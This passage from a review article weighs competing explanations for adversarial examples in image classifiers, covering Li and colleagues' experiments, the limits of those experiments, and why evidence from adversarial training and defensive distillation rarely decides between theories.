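| Both together | A different final layer without either property | Higher accuracy, lower confidence |
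| Forced connections between parts of a class | Hard images removed from CIFAR-10 | Higher accuracy |
| Too many classes | Two to ten MNIST digits | Lower accuracy with more classes |
| Classes too close together | Three datasets with different spacing | Higher accuracy with wider spacing |

They concluded that geometric factors are the more direct causes, while statistical ones mainly make a network more confident in its errors.

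The softmax experiment compared a softmax network with one that gave each class a separate probability. Under softmax, when the correct class loses probability, some wrong class must gain it. The softmax network lost accuracy faster with perturbations below about 0.1, but above that the order reversed. The second network's accuracy then fell almost to zero, so its lower confidence in its answers did not protect it against strong perturbations.

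The experiment on hard images has the best controls. Li and colleagues trained ten small networks on CIFAR-10 for 25 epochs and identified the training images that all ten always got wrong. They then trained a larger network without those images and compared it with one trained on the full dataset and another trained with the same number of random images removed. Removing the hard images raised accuracy under attack and slightly lowered clean accuracy. The researchers suspect that a network has to form narrow "bridges" through pixel space to connect such images with the rest of their class. But images that every network gets wrong are likely to include mislabelled ones, so the result fits Tanay and Griffin's overfitting account just as well.

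For the spacing test, the researchers built three datasets of 11 classes, each with 1,000 training and 50 test images, and trained a ResNet-50 on each dataset. In the first dataset, the classes were photo-editing styles applied to the same pictures, so images from different classes could be more alike than images from the same class. In the second, they were ordinary ImageNet categories. In the third, they were bands of brightness, with every pixel given a random value from 0 to 23 in the first class, from 24 to 47 in the second, and so on. The network trained on the brightness bands was the most robust, and the one trained on the styles was the least. Robustness fell when the bands overlapped more.

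That result makes sense, but it is about how far apart the classes are. Even a perfect classifier of the bands would start to fail once an attacker brightened every pixel by about 12 of its 255 steps, because the image would then be halfway to the next band. Photographs of cats and dogs differ from each other by much more than the perturbations that confuse networks, so class spacing can't be the main reason the networks' margins are so small.

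The result for the number of classes is also hard to credit to one theory. The margin is the distance to the nearest rival class, so if everything else stays the same, adding classes can reduce the margin but not increase it. Every account in the table predicts this effect.

The experiments have other limits. Li and colleagues deliberately chose a weak attack, because a strong one might have reduced every network to the same low accuracy. As a result, some of the differences they found may come from gradient masking. This is most likely for the replacement final layers, whose outputs shrink with distance from stored patterns and can leave FGSM without a usable gradient. Weight decay is also a doubtful test of linearity, because a linear function with small weights is as linear as one with large weights. The spacing test used only 550 test images per dataset, so an accuracy near 50 per cent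 has a margin of sampling error of about four points either way. None of the experiments tested near ties, stalling or superposition.

Li and colleagues' most useful contribution may be their argument that a working defence is only half the evidence for a cause, though its inventors often conclude that they have found the cause. If a factor is a cause, making it worse should also make the network less robust. Their spacing test met this standard, with one dataset easier than ordinary photographs and one harder. So did Galloway and colleagues' work on batch normalisation, in which adding a single normalised layer sharply reduced robustness. Nobody has run such a test for BANG, the method designed to cure stalling, by deliberately making stalling worse and measuring the margins.

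### Why the evidence rarely decides

Some explanations restate what they are meant to explain. An adversarial example is by definition an image on which a network changes its answer and a person does not. Trusov and colleagues therefore repeat part of the definition when they trace adversarial examples to a mismatch between how people and networks make decisions. The claim becomes informative only when someone specifies the mismatch and measures it separately, as Salvatore and colleagues tried to do with the dimension of class regions.

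Another obstacle is that adversarial training, the most reliable way to make a network robust, changes many things at once. After it, Paiton and colleagues found larger margins, flatter boundaries and a different mix of wrong classes around each image. They measured the mix by its entropy, which is zero if every nearby boundary leads to the same wrong class. The entropy rose from 1.41 to 1.98 for deer but fell from 1.74 to 1.39 for ships. Other teams have found that adversarial training shrinks logit gaps, lowers the dimension of class regions and seems to reduce superposition. Supporters of each theory can therefore cite adversarial training as confirmation. But because all these quantities change together, comparing networks with and without it doesn't show which changes made the network robust and which were side effects.

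Defences that block an attack without moving the boundary have caused more confusion. Defensive distillation trains a second network on the softened probabilities of a first one. It divides the logits by a large constant during training but not afterwards, which makes the finished network's logit gaps so large that the loss gradient practically vanishes. If researchers had tested it only with early gradient attacks, the results would have been good evidence that overconfident training labels cause adversarial examples. Akhtar and Mian report that it failed almost completely against three attacks that Carlini and Wagner designed in response. Careful testing doesn't always prevent this confusion. The 2021 survey mentions thirteen defences whose inventors had allowed for attackers who knew how the defences worked, and other researchers broke all thirteen.

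Small datasets make it hard to know how far a result extends. For example, the figures for deer and ships come from ten test images each. Several of the training-based accounts were first supported by experiments on the simple dataset MNIST. Attacks on MNIST use much larger perturbations, and a network can fail there for reasons that have little to do with the invisible changes that fool it on photographs.

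Researchers also mean different things by "manifold". For example, three definitions give different results for a CIFAR-10 photograph with added random noise too weak to change a network's confident answer. By Stutz and colleagues' definition, the noisy image is off the data manifold, because no camera would produce that noise. Xiao and colleagues call the 500 directions of greatest variance on-manifold, so about a sixth of the noise's squared length is on the manifold and the rest is off it. The image is still inside what Salvatore and colleagues call the network's perceptual manifold, which contains everything the network confidently puts in that class. The claim that "adversarial examples lie off the manifold" can therefore be true in one paper and false in another, even when the researchers agree about the images.

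Researchers also use "uncertainty" in different senses. Cubuk and colleagues mean a small logit gap in one network, whereas Smith and Gal, like Shu and colleagues, mean disagreement between networks. Evidence that Bayesian networks fail to detect attacks therefore doesn't count against Cubuk and colleagues' theory, and their power law doesn't support the Bayesian theory.
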